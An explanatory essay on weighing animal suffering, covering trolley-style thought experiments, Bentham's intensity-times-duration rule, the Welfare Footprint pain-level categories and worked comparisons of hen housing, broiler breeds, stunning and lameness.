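# Weighing animal lives and suffering: trolley-style trade-offs and whether acting well requires them

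## Trolley cases, aggregation and the measurement of animal pain

Much of animal ethics, the study of how people should treat other animals, concerns trade-offs. A vet may have to decide whether a painful operation is worth the lameness it would cure, and a charity whether to spend its money on hens or on fish. One approach is trolley-style reasoning, named after a thought experiment about a runaway tram, which compares the harms to two groups in a forced choice where one group's loss is the other's gain. It is often used with aggregation, which means combining harms or benefits across times or individuals into one total and ranking the options by that total. People disagree about whether acting well towards animals requires either of these, and some of the disagreement comes from treating questions with different answers as one question.

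### The trolley problem and the cows

The trolley case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). She imagined a tram driver who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one life to save five, yet the idea appals most people. Foot argued that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to help others, and she held that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter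 than the duty to help them.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, made the puzzle harder by replacing the driver with a passer-by who finds a switch beside the track. If the passer-by does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's explanation seems to imply that she should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought that the passer-by is permitted to throw the switch, but that a surgeon is not permitted to cut up a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients. She called the task of explaining this difference "the trolley problem". Hallvard Lillehammer records, in a collection of essays also called *The Trolley Problem*, that she later changed her mind about the passer-by.

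In the original trolley problem, Foot and Thomson took it that killing five is worse than killing one, and asked why this seems to decide some cases and not others. They were not asking how many lives equal one. The term also has a looser sense, which Lillehammer distinguishes from Thomson's, covering any schematic thought experiment in which a few actors choose between a few actions with fixed outcomes. The animal version is a trolley problem in this looser sense. In Daily Philosophy's *How Many Cows Does It Take?*, a trolley is heading for n cows, and diverting it will kill one person. Is there a value of n at which you would pull the switch? The article tries 8 billion, a cow for everyone on Earth, and leaves the answer open.

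Four features define a case of this kind: there are two options, the person choosing knows what each will bring about, the same individuals are on the tracks whatever she does, and she has no prior responsibility for the danger. The last feature fits Thomson's bystander, who just happens to be there, better than it fits Foot's driver, who is in charge of the tram. A farmer's decision about how to house hens has none of these features. There are many possible barns, nobody knows exactly how the birds will fare in each, the decision affects which birds ever hatch, and the birds are at risk because the farmer put them there.

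Foot and Thomson knew that their cases left a lot out. Foot remarked that in real life the death of the man on the track would hardly ever be certain, since he might find a foothold in the side of the tunnel and cling on. Thomson pointed out that a bystander runs a moral risk because, for all she knows, the five are gangsters who tied the one man to the other track. In *Off the Rails*, the anthropologists Paolo Heywood and Adam Reed (2023) defend the simplification as the whole point of the exercise, since philosophers strip a case down to see which detail changes people's judgement. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), however, argues in *What does matter?* that principles drawn from trolley cases are no help with useful activities that put unidentified others at risk, the source of most harm outside crime.

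### Four comparisons in one question

The cow question looks like a request for a single number, but an answer can depend on four different comparisons.

- **Intensity with duration.** Intensity means how unpleasant an experience is at a moment. A cow that dies on impact suffers differently from one that lies injured beside the track for an hour.
- **One species with another.** Someone has to judge whether a cow's agony is as bad as a person's.
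- **Many individuals with few.** There are n cows and one human being, and it is a substantive claim that the cows' losses add up to something larger than the loss of any one cow.
- **Death with suffering.** The question mentions only deaths, yet a person may believe that death costs a cow rather little and that pain costs it a great deal.

Diverting the trolley also means killing somebody, and many ethicists believe in limits on harming one individual to help others, whatever the totals.

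Suppose three people all answer "1,000 cows". The first thinks a cow's death is a thousandth as bad as a person's and adds up the harms. The second thinks it is a tenth as bad, but also thinks that killing a person is justified only if it prevents at least a hundred times as much harm as it causes. The third cares little about the deaths of cows and was picturing a long, painful end for the herd. They agree about the trolley but would disagree about many other choices, such as whether to kill a lame cow now or treat her over several painful weeks. The number alone isn't enough to work out their views. An exchange rate, meaning the amount of one harm that someone judges as bad as a unit of another, is informative only if it is clear which harms it compares and what else affected it.

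### Bentham's rule and equal consideration

The best-known proposal for comparing intensity with duration comes from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, listed the circumstances that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. For one person considering a single pain, these are its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. For judging an act's consequences, he added the chance that the sensation will be followed by more of the same kind, and the chance that it won't be followed by the opposite kind. The last circumstance is extent, the number of people affected. To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures and pains for each person and then adds the results across everyone.

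Bentham did not write down a multiplication in that passage, though later writers did. A teaching page from Lander University gives the magnitude of a pleasure as its duration times its intensity, and this is what people usually mean by Bentham's rule:

value of an episode = intensity × duration

Ten minutes of pain at intensity 6 then count the same as an hour at intensity 1. When intensity varies, the natural extension is to sum it moment by moment. Brian Skyrms and Louis Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, write this as an integral of intensity over time. The order of the moments therefore makes no difference, so a pain that fades is as bad as the same pain in reverse.

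Intensity is harder to put a number on than duration, which a clock can measure. Tom Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham himself described intensity as "not susceptible of precise expression", and infers that many comparisons of mixed pleasures and pains will be imprecise too. Skyrms and Narens are somewhat more hopeful about a single individual. If someone can say which of two episodes is worse, for episodes of varying lengths, then under fairly strong idealisations one can build a scale for that individual with a real zero, because an episode that lasts no time has no value. But the size of the unit remains arbitrary, which is a problem when comparing two individuals.

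In their example, Peter gets 5 units of welfare from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 from A and 3 from B. Both options total 7. If we measure Peter's welfare in units a hundred times smaller, A wins by 502 to 403, even though nothing about Peter has changed. To add their welfare meaningfully, we need a further reason to think that Peter's units and Paul's are the same size. This problem is at least as hard when we add a person's welfare to a hen's.

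One would also need a common unit to apply the principle that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer put at the centre of *Animal Liberation* (1975), the equal consideration of interests. Singer argued that the like interests of different beings count equally, whatever their species. If a pig and a person are in equally bad pain, relieving the pig's pain matters as much as relieving the person's. If the pig's pain is worse and there is only one dose of painkiller, the pig should have it. The principle doesn't determine how much pain the pig is in, which has to be judged from evidence.

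Equal consideration is compatible with treating individuals differently and with valuing some lives more than others. Singer allows that killing an adult human who can plan for the future may be worse than killing a mouse, because the human has more at stake. Daily Philosophy imagines a vegan who holds that a cow's life is worth as much as a person's and would therefore divert the trolley to save two cows. That conclusion assumes that the lives have equal value, that their values can be added together, and that one should be willing to kill, none of which follows from equal consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists aggregation and equal consideration among eleven claims that classical utilitarians combined, and notes that most pairs are logically independent. A person can give a hen's pain its full weight and still deny that many small pains add up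 to a large one.

### The four pain levels

Animal welfare scientists need a way to grade the intensity of pain in animals that cannot describe it. A widely used scheme comes from the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that estimates how much animals suffer on farms and elsewhere. Its *Pain Intensity Categories* uses "Pain", with a capital letter, for any felt negative state, including hunger, fear and frustration as well as pain from injury. Intensity means how unpleasant the state is for the animal, not how strong its cause is, so the same burn could be more intense for one animal than for another. The scheme has four levels, defined mainly by how much the Pain disrupts what the animal does.

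| Level | Can the animal ignore it? | Eating, moving, foraging | Play, exploration and other motivated behaviour | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | Most of the time | Normal | Normal | Drugs should have no effect |
| Hurtful | For a while, given distraction | Somewhat impaired | Less frequent or shorter | Typical drugs at typical doses |
| Disabling | Only very briefly | Substantially disrupted | Not expected | Higher doses or stronger drugs |
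| Excruciating | No | Completely disrupted | Impossible | Perhaps only anaesthesia or unconsciousness |

Excruciating pain is pain that individuals do not normally tolerate even for a few seconds, such as that of scalding or severe burning. In humans, it is the level at which many would choose to die. An animal in this state may scream, shake or run towards a predator to escape the pain. The institute asks researchers to use this label cautiously. "Disabling" pain is named for what it prevents an animal from doing, not for a physical disability. An animal at that level may be quiet, since prey species tend to hide their pain.

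Definitions like these give different observers something to check, which is an advantage over asking them to rate suffering out of ten. But disruption is harder to see in an animal that already does little. A hen in a bare cage has little foraging or play to give up, so an observer would have to rely more on other signs, such as her response to painkillers.

The institute uses these levels to calculate Cumulative Pain, the time an animal spends at each level. At a workshop in London in 2024, the group, under the name Welfare Footprint Project, explained the method using piglet castration as an example. Researchers divide the experience into phases and estimate how long each phase lasts and the probability that the pain is at each level. During the cutting, piglets without anaesthetic scream longer, more often and at a higher pitch than piglets with it. They also struggle to escape, and their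 brain activity shifts. The researchers think the screams rule out annoying pain, are hard to reconcile with hurtful pain, and fit the two highest levels better. They then multiply each probability by the phase's duration. For example, if the cutting lasted two minutes and the probabilities were 60% excruciating and 40% disabling (invented figures), this phase would contribute 72 seconds of excruciating pain and 48 seconds of disabling pain. The researchers add up the phases to get a total for each level, and for a whole population they also account for how many animals have the experience.

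The group presents its work as a descendant of Bentham's, but where Bentham's rule multiplies duration by intensity, the researchers multiply duration by probability and never give intensity a number. Their result is four separate amounts of time, one for each category of pain. The definitions rank disabling pain above hurtful pain but don't set how many hours of one equal an hour of the other, so anyone who wants a single total has to find a conversion rate elsewhere.

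The method adds up time across animals, but the Welfare Footprint Project has reservations about relying on totals alone. Twenty hours of disabling pain could mean five hours for each of four animals or all twenty for one. The group finds the second case more troubling and was working on a measure of inequality to report alongside the totals.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that acting well requires weighing harms could mean that the balance of harms determines whether an act is right. On a utilitarian view, an act is right because it produces at least as great a balance of good over bad as any alternative. This criterion of rightness could be true even if nobody had ever calculated the balance.

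The claim that acting well requires weighing could also mean that people should decide by weighing. That is a claim about a decision procedure, and a criterion of right action does not settle it. R. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew this distinction in reply to critics who rejected the theory because it was so hard to apply. He argued that they confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. Brad Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, also separates the two, since someone may judge acts by their consequences without calculating them before each decision. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through his procedure "previously to every moral judgment", though he thought people should keep it in view. Warke goes further, siding with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who read Bentham's principle as a standard for evaluating conduct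 and not for guiding it.

Practice in weighing might still make someone a better agent. Heywood and Reed observe that because life can involve tragic choices, people often regard thinking about how they would make them as "a virtuous exercise". Somebody who has worried about the cows might be more honest or careful when a hard case arrives. This is partly a psychological claim, and the exercise could have the opposite effect, for example by getting people used to treating animals as quantities.

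Some people think that most practical decisions about animals need no aggregation, because one option is better for every animal concerned or a sound rule already covers the case. Others reply that a funder who pays for work on hens and not on fish has compared them whether or not she admits it, and that if she writes down how much weight she gives each, the weights can at least be corrected. These positions are sometimes closer than they sound. Someone could consistently believe that total harms and benefits determine whether an act is right, that a farm inspector should still follow the rulebook, and that a grant-maker with a fixed budget should calculate the totals. The two sides would still disagree about how many real choices are like the grant-maker's.

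## Checking whether a choice needs any weighing

Two hours of a pain are worse than one hour of it, and we can see this without an exchange rate between harms. Some real decisions about animals are nearly as simple, so it makes sense to look for an easy answer before attempting a hard calculation. One option may be at least as good as the other in every respect that matters. If it isn't, it may still be better at any exchange rate a sensible person would accept. And moral theories that disagree about how to weigh harms sometimes recommend the same action.

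### Dominance: battery cages and aviaries

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that counts and better in at least one. Housing for laying hens is a well-studied example. A hen in a battery cage has less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper, and no nest or perch. An aviary is a barn where hens move freely between open tiers and have nests and perches. The Welfare Footprint Institute defined four levels of pain and estimated how long the average hen in each system spends at each level during her laying life, which it assumed to last 40 to 60 weeks in both systems.

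| Pain level | Time spared by an aviary, per hen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 4,645 hours | 70% |
| Hurtful | 2,313 hours (1,200 to 3,400) | 57% |
| Disabling | 275 hours (180 to 370) | 63% |
| Excruciating | Little or none | About 3 minutes in both systems |

The ranges are the institute's own. The percentages and the three minutes come from Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* (2023), and the hours of annoying pain come from *Welfare Footprint Project*, a forum summary of the same research. Another summary, *Improving hen welfare*, gives the reduction in excruciating pain as 36 seconds. On these figures, aviary hens spend less time in pain at the three milder levels and no more at the highest. Two people could disagree widely about how many hours of hurtful pain equal an hour of disabling pain and still agree that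 the aviary hen suffers less.

That conclusion covers only pain. Aviaries cost more to run, and Our World in Data notes that more hens may die in cage-free barns when producers are new to them, though the difference disappears with experience. In the aviaries' favor, the figures also leave out pleasures such as dustbathing, which a battery cage prevents. A decision-maker who cares about all of these needs to know more than the hours of pain.

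Comparing the average time hens spend at each level of pain avoids any exchange rate between intensities, but it still involves adding up across hens. Hardly any hen suffers exactly the average three minutes of excruciating pain. According to *Welfare Footprint Project*, a flock of 50,000 suffers about 2,000 hours of it, at one to three hours for each affected bird, so perhaps one hen in fifty suffers any at all. A hen who breaks a bone falling from a perch might have been better off in a cage. Someone who refuses to trade her loss against other hens' gains could still choose the aviary because it gives every hen better prospects before anyone knows which of them will get hurt.

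The hours also count simultaneous pains separately, so an hour in which a hen has a fracture and nowhere to forage counts twice. This is why working back from the percentages gives a battery-caged hen about 11,000 hours of pain across the four levels, when a life of 80 weeks contains fewer than 9,000 waking hours. Schuck-Paim and Alonso, in *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare*, expect the stronger of two pains to draw attention away from the weaker, so these sums probably exaggerate the gap at the milder levels. Correcting them seems unlikely to favour the cage, because a mild pain drops out only when a worse one is present.

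### Slower-growing chickens

A single small drawback is enough to prevent dominance, as happens with chickens raised for meat (broilers). Food companies that sign the Better Chicken Commitment promise, among other things, to use slower-growing breeds. A conventional broiler reaches 2.5 kg in about 42 days and a slower-growing one in about 56, so the slower-growing bird has longer in which to suffer. Even so, according to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment*, it has 33 fewer hours of disabling pain (range 13 to 53), 79 fewer hours of hurtful pain (−99 to 260) and 25 fewer seconds of excruciating pain (5 to 45). But it has more annoying pain, by 15 hours according to *Improving hen welfare*. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* suggests that this is because the bird lives two weeks longer.

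So the slower-growing bird doesn't dominate level by level. But we can still rank the two birds if we assume that an hour at a worse level is at least as bad as an hour at a milder one. Instead of comparing the time at each level, we compare the time at each level *or worse*. The slower-growing bird then has:

- 25 fewer seconds of excruciating pain
- 33 fewer hours of disabling pain or worse
- 112 fewer hours of hurtful pain or worse
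- 97 fewer hours of pain of any kind

To see why this is enough, let w₁ to w₄ be the badness of an hour at each level, from annoying up to excruciating, and let T₁ to T₄ be the time at that level or worse. The total badness is

w₁T₁ + (w₂ − w₁)T₂ + (w₃ − w₂)T₃ + (w₄ − w₃)T₄

If the weights never fall as pain gets worse, none of the brackets is negative. So if every T is smaller for one bird than for another, its total is also smaller under any such weights. Economists call this reasoning stochastic dominance and use it to compare risky investments.

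The range for hurtful pain is a bigger problem than the hours of annoying pain. At the lower end of that range, the slower-growing bird has 99 *more* hours of hurtful pain, and neither version of dominance holds. The hours also don't measure whether two more weeks of life are good or bad for a broiler apart from the pain in them.

### Finding the break-even weight

When neither option dominates, one can calculate the break-even weight, which is the exchange rate at which the two come out equal. The choice then depends only on whether the true weight is above or below it. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* gives an example in which a bird in system A has 1,000 hours of hurtful pain and a bird in system B has 5 hours of disabling pain. The birds are equally badly off if an hour of disabling pain is 200 times as bad as an hour of hurtful pain. Anyone who thinks 200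 is too high should judge A worse, even if they don't know whether the right figure is 5 or 50.

On the most pessimistic estimates, a slower-growing broiler has 99 more hours of hurtful pain than a fast-growing one, 15 more of annoying pain and only 13 fewer of disabling pain. Even if we count the annoying hours as hurtful ones, it would still be better off as long as disabling pain is more than about nine times as bad as hurtful pain. This case also assumes that the estimates for disabling and hurtful pain are both wrong in the unfavourable direction. The Welfare Footprint Institute thinks the true benefit is probably larger than it estimated, because it left out infections, skin sores and muscle disorders, which are more common in fast-growing birds.

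The same method shows that the aviary's dominance over the battery cage depends on one debatable judgement. The institute attributes about 324 hours of disabling pain to the frustration of a caged hen's natural behaviour. A commenter on *Welfare Footprint Project* was surprised that the lack of a nest could rank with the worst pain of a broken keel, the ridge of bone to which the wing muscles attach. If the frustration counts only as hurtful pain, the aviary's advantage in disabling pain disappears, and the aviary hen may even have up to 49 hours more of it. The overall case for the aviary is less fragile, because she would also have some 2,600 fewer hours of hurtful pain, so the cage would be better only if disabling pain were more than about 54 times as bad as hurtful pain.

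A brief agony is harder to compare with longer, milder pain. Many slaughterhouses stun broilers in electrified water, and settings that reduce damage to the carcass are less effective at making the birds unconscious. Lameness hurts less intensely than ineffective stunning but lasts much longer. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, who developed these comparisons at the institute, give the following midpoint estimates, in seconds per bird.

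| Harm | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effective waterbath stunning, average broiler | 62 | 70 | 1 |
| Low-damage waterbath stunning, average broiler | 68 | 156 | 70 |
| Waterbath stunning, worst case (conscious until scalding) | 154 | 367 | 116 |
| Lameness, average fast-growing broiler | 805,464 | 193,068 | 0 |
| Lameness, worst case | 1,384,200 | 1,591,920 | 0 |
| Chronic hunger, breeding birds | 15,014,160 | 7,056,000 | 0 |
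| Frustrated behaviour, caged hens | 10,930,500 | 1,165,500 | 0 |
| Removal from the barn and transport, average cage-free hen | 41,184 | 90,180 | 2 |
| Keel fractures, average cage-free hen | 5,201,352 | 371,952 | 0 |

To compare low-damage stunning with average lameness, let a second of disabling pain count as 1, a second of hurtful pain as h and a second of excruciating pain as E. The two harms are equal when

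68h + 156 + 70E = 805,464h + 193,068

which gives

E = (192,912 + 805,396h) / 70

If hurtful pain counts for nothing (h = 0), E is about 2,756. If it is a tenth as bad as disabling pain, E is about 3,900, and if it is just as bad, about 14,260. So for poor stunning to be the worse harm, one second of excruciating pain would have to be worse than at least 46 minutes of disabling pain, or than about 65 minutes on the middle assumption. (The text accompanying the table gives the worst-case lameness figures for the average bird by mistake, but its ratios of roughly 3,000 and 14,000 come from the correct row.)

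People disagree about whether a ratio in the thousands is credible. In *Dimensions of Pain workshop summary and updated conclusions*, Rethink Priorities favours a presumption that moderate or worse pains do more harm overall when they last thousands of times longer, but keeps about 20% credence in the opposite view. Still, the calculation narrows the disagreement, because someone who is sure that the ratio is below 1,000 can regard lameness as the greater harm without deciding between 10 and 500.

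Comparing the pain that two reforms would prevent changes the break-even weight, because effective stunning still leaves some pain and slower-growing breeds still go lame. Per bird, better stunning prevents 69 seconds of excruciating pain and 86 seconds of disabling pain. Switching to a slower-growing breed prevents 25 seconds of excruciating pain, 33 hours of disabling pain and 79 hours of hurtful pain. Leaving annoying pain aside, the two reforms do equal good when E is about 2,700 if hurtful pain counts for nothing, and about 9,200 if it is as bad as disabling pain. Schuck-Paim and colleagues add that lameness has other effects missing from the table, including infections, dehydration and poor sleep, which would raise the break-even weight.

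The number of animals affected also matters. Farmers restrict the feed of the birds that produce broiler chicks, and the hunger lasts so long that, if hurtful and disabling pain are equally bad, low-damage stunning would be worse only if E were above 300,000. But that compares one breeding bird with one broiler, and a breeding bird has many chicks. If, hypothetically, a stunning reform protected a hundred broilers for every breeding bird that a hunger reform protected, the break-even value of E would fall to about 3,150.

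Money has the same effect, because the table leaves out the cost of preventing each harm. Suppose that better stunning cost a hundredth as much per bird as preventing lameness. The same money could protect a hundred birds from bad stunning or one from lameness, and the break-even weight would drop from 2,756 to about 25 if hurtful pain counts for nothing, or from 14,260 to about 139 if it counts as much as disabling pain. Spending money on lameness first could then be a mistake even if lameness is the worse harm. In practice, the Stockholm Environment Institute reports slightly higher production costs for slower-growing birds, and Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence* notes that companies also object to the birds' higher emissions.

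### Furnished cages

A furnished cage gives each hen at least 750 cm², not much more than a sheet of A4, and has a nest area, perches and something to scratch. The European Union banned battery cages in 2012, and many producers moved to furnished ones. Compared with a furnished cage, an aviary spares a hen 1,410 hours of hurtful pain and 4,065 hours of annoying pain, according to *Welfare Footprint Project*. But the published findings don't give a figure for the two worst levels of pain in this comparison. The 275 hours of disabling pain that an aviary spares a hen applies only to the comparison with battery cages.

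Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of helping animals, pointed out this gap in a discussion of Fairless, Murar and Cox's *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* (2026). On his reading of the institute's results, it is unclear whether aviary hens have more or less disabling and excruciating pain than hens in furnished cages. A difference in either direction is plausible. Aviaries offer better nesting, but Our World in Data says cage-free hens may break their keels more often, perhaps because they have more room to fly into things. Some recent studies contest this.

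Dominance therefore fails, even in the version that counts time at each level or worse. We can calculate a break-even weight only by guessing the missing numbers. If an aviary added 20 hours of disabling pain, that pain would have to be about 70 times as bad as hurtful pain before the furnished cage was better, even ignoring the hours of annoying pain. If it added one minute of excruciating pain, that pain would have to be 84,600 times as bad as hurtful pain. Someone who thinks the true ratios are much lower can favour the aviary without knowing the missing figures. This doesn't help people who give lexical priority to the worst pain, meaning they think no amount of a lesser pain can outweigh any amount of it. For them, the choice depends on whether aviaries increase or reduce excruciating pain, which they don't know.

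Newer work may strengthen the case for aviaries. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue in *The pain echo chamber* that barren environments amplify pain in captive animals. A summary of the argument, *Why pain in barren farming systems is worse than commonly recognized*, explains that the same injury may hurt more, last longer and heal less easily in these environments. If this is also true of furnished cages, the existing comparison underestimates how much pain an aviary prevents. Two of the people making this argument also produced the original estimates, so the argument doesn't independently support those estimates.

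Even a clear ranking of the two systems wouldn't tell campaigners what to ask for. In *Consider advocating for furnished cages instead of cage-free aviaries?*, Grilo assigns weights to the four levels and still ranks the aviary highest. But he estimates that moving from a battery cage to a furnished cage achieves 70.6% of the improvement that an aviary would, and raises the cost of eggs by only about a quarter as much. He tentatively suggests campaigning for furnished cages in parts of Africa and Asia. One objection in the replies to his post was that a producer who has just bought furnished cages will want to use them for 15 to 25 years. Another was that a system in which hens can't dustbathe is unacceptable, however well it scores. More precise pain estimates would not resolve this disagreement, which is mostly about politics, investment and minimum standards.

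### When moral theories agree

Other decisions set an animal's pain against something people want. People disagree even more about how much each should count, but sometimes the human gain is so small and the animal's loss so large that the disagreement doesn't change the decision.

James Rachels (2004), in *The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism*, started from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Modern meat production causes animals a great deal of pain, and he did not think that enjoying the taste of meat justified it. He regarded the principle as common sense. Accepting it doesn't require believing that animals have rights, that their interests count equally with ours, or that the right act is the one with the best total consequences.

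Alastair Norcross (2004) makes a similar point in *Puppies, Pigs, and People* with a story about Fred, who can no longer taste chocolate. Fred discovers that puppies under extreme stress produce a hormone that would let him taste it again, so he keeps puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them and kills them. Nearly everyone thinks Fred acts wrongly, and nobody needs to work out how much chocolate a puppy is worth to reach that judgment. Norcross asks what makes Fred worse than someone who could eat something else but buys factory-farmed meat for its taste.

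One difference is that Fred hurts the puppies himself, while a single shopper probably has no effect on a huge industry. Norcross replies with some arithmetic. Suppose that farmers would raise 250,000 fewer chickens a year if 10,000 people stopped eating chicken, but would not react to any smaller change. One person who stops then has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that reduction, which averages out to 25 fewer chickens a year. This calculation combines probabilities and numbers of birds, but it doesn't use an exchange rate between a chicken's pain and a person's pleasure.

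David DeGrazia (2009) answers without that arithmetic in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis*. He argues that people should make every reasonable effort not to financially support institutions that cause extensive and unnecessary harm, and that factory farms are such institutions. The basis is "very broad" because he assumes only that sentient animals have some moral status, not that they have rights or are entitled to equal consideration. A utilitarian, a defender of animal rights and someone who thinks animals matter much less than people could all accept the argument for their own reasons.

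This still seems to be weighing, since someone had to judge that a pleasant taste is trivial and that months of severe pain are grave. But it is much less demanding, because the judgement would be the same whether an hour of a chicken's pain counted for half as much as an hour of human pain or a twentieth as much. In that respect, it resembles a break-even test in which the break-even weight is far outside the disputed range.

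Not everyone agrees. Peter Carruthers (1992), in *The Animals Issue*, denied that animals have moral standing in their own right, and treated cruelty as wrong mainly for what it shows about the cruel person's character. Someone who accepts his view can reject DeGrazia's starting point. The theories also soon disagree with each other as the harm becomes less severe or the human need more serious. DeGrazia extends his conclusion to traditional family farms only tentatively, and a person who can't easily get adequate food without animal products has a much better reason than taste. The argument also doesn't rank beef, chicken and eggs for someone who will continue to eat some of them, or show whether to work on stunning or lameness first, because both involve grave harm to animals.

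### How many decisions are easy?

The Welfare Footprint Institute says its separate figures for each pain level can already rank "most welfare challenges and farm animal production scenarios", but it doesn't give a count. There also doesn't seem to be any systematic study of how many real decisions by farmers, vets, shoppers and funders needed an exchange rate.

The institute's chicken table allows a rough check. Its nine harms make 36 pairs, and dominance ranks only 12 of them. Comparing the time spent at each pain level or worse doesn't rank any more. In 22 of the remaining 24 pairs, one harm involves more excruciating pain and the other involves more of the milder kinds. The last two pairs compare severe lameness, which causes more disabling pain, with keel fractures and with frustrated behaviour in cages, which cause more hurtful pain.

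Break-even weights help with many of these. The lowest among the 22 pairs is about 790, for the pair that compares a broiler that remains conscious until scalding with the removal and transport of a cage-free hen. So anyone confident that excruciating pain is less than 790 times as bad as disabling pain can rank all 22 without choosing an exact ratio. Someone who thinks the ratio could be anywhere between 100 and 10,000 can't rank several of them.

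The table isn't a fair sample of decisions, because it illustrates a discussion of difficult trade-offs and includes pairs of harms that nobody would have to choose between. Proposed reforms are probably easier to judge, since campaigners look for changes that help animals in several ways at once. So "most" is more believable for choices between a current practice and a proposed reform than for choices between two reforms that address different harms.

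Some evidence about the harder kind of choice comes from Ambitious Impact, an organisation that helps start charities. It used to convert all pain into equivalent amounts of disabling pain, but in April 2026 it decided to give priority to results that keep the levels of pain separate, because it was so unsure of the conversion rates. In the discussion of Fairless and colleagues' update, Morgan Fairless says that the separate figures already allow reasonable guesses about which ways of helping animals are cost-effective. He would rather spend research money on measuring pain in different farming systems than on surveys about how much worse one level is than another. This is one researcher's judgement, but his organisation has tried both methods.

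Earlier in the same discussion, Grilo had asked the organisation to keep a combined figure alongside the separate ones, so that its trade-offs would stay open to correction. He also noted that comparing an hour of disabling pain in a shrimp with an hour in a human may be more uncertain than comparing two levels of pain in one species. Separate figures for each level of pain help a funder whose options differ mainly in how long the same kind of pain lasts. But a funder choosing between preventing a minute of agony and preventing weeks of lameness still has to judge how much worse the agony is.

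## Brief severe pain against long milder pain: the ethical arguments

In *How Much Should We Focus on Slaughter?*, Hungerford (2018) reported the argument she had heard most often for why people who want to spare chickens pain should work on the chickens' lives rather than their slaughter. If a chicken's death takes 30 seconds from the moment a worker shackles her, the rest of her life, about 47 days, lasts 135,360 times as long. According to this argument, slaughter therefore deserves attention only if dying is 135,360 times worse than living on the farm.

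Hungerford, who worked on farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy, did not endorse this conclusion. She thought slaughter might well be that much worse, and that nobody really knows how to compare brief suffering with long suffering. Some people had told her they would of course rather be boiled alive than spend a lifetime in a cage, while others said with equal passion that they would choose the cage. Hardly any of them had experienced anything that would let them do more than guess.

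Part of the problem is the figures. A farm chicken isn't in pain for all of her 47 days. On Schuck-Paim and colleagues' estimates, an average fast-growing broiler is in pain from lameness for about a million seconds, roughly a quarter of that time, and her comfortable hours add nothing to the case for improving farms. Clock time may also be the wrong measure. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes the intuition that an experience makes more difference to welfare if it feels longer. If each second of dying felt like ten, the ratio of 135,360 would fall to 13,536, though whether felt time is what counts is disputable. Even with better figures, it would still be an open question whether to multiply the intensity of pain by its duration at all.

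### Four ways to compare one pair of pains

A hypothetical chicken is lame for ten days, in pain of intensity 5 for 16 waking hours a day, a total of 9,600 minutes. She then has one minute of agony at intensity 100 when she is slaughtered.

Bentham's rule scores the agony at 100 units and the lameness at 48,000. One argument for the rule is that a pain of constant intensity hurts as much on the tenth day as on the first, so it is hard to see why the tenth day should count for less. If the pain becomes harder to bear as it continues, its intensity has risen, and the rule already counts that increase.

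Jamie Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), thought that intense suffering deserves more weight than this. He imagined two serious pains, one four times as intense as the other, and judged that one hour of the stronger pain would be worse than far more than four hours of the milder one. On this view, badness is f(intensity) × duration, where f rises faster than intensity does. If f is the square of intensity, the lameness is still 24 times worse than the agony. With the cube, the lameness is slightly worse, and with the fourth power, the agony is about 17 times worse. The agony becomes worse once the exponent exceeds about 3.06, so someone can agree with Mayerfeld and still give the lameness during life priority over the agony at slaughter.

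His view makes sense only if we can measure intensity independently of trade-offs between intensity and duration. We could instead call one pain four times as intense as another when an hour of it is as bad as four hours of the other. Skyrms and Narens in effect build their scale this way, which makes Bentham's rule true by definition. A follower of Bentham and a follower of Mayerfeld may then be recommending the same trade-offs but measuring intensity differently.

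People who give lexical priority to extreme suffering don't use an exchange rate between severe and milder pain. They compare how long an animal spends in unbearable pain and consider milder pain only to break a tie. If intensity 100 is unbearable and intensity 5 is not, they would judge the agony worse than the lameness, even if the lameness lasted a century.

Finally, duration might matter more once a pain is bad enough to block pleasure. An animal with a slightly stiff neck can still enjoy the rest of its day, but weeks of disabling pain can take away everything it enjoys. If our chicken would otherwise have had pleasure of intensity 3, each lame minute leaves her 8 units worse off, 5 from pain and 3 from lost pleasure. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk concentrate on the everyday lives of farm animals because transport and slaughter are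 temporary. Lost pleasure would give them another reason to concentrate on everyday life.

| View | Badness | One minute of agony | Ten days of lameness | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Simple multiplication | intensity × duration | 100 | 48,000 | Lameness, 480 times |
| Rising weights, square | intensity² × duration | 10,000 | 240,000 | Lameness, 24 times |
| Rising weights, cube | intensity³ × duration | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | Lameness, 1.2 times |
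| Rising weights, fourth power | intensity⁴ × duration | 100,000,000 | 6,000,000 | Agony, 17 times |
| Lexical priority | unbearable minutes first | 1 | 0 | Agony, whatever the duration |
| Blocked pleasure | (intensity + lost pleasure) × duration | 103 | 76,800 | Lameness, 746 times |

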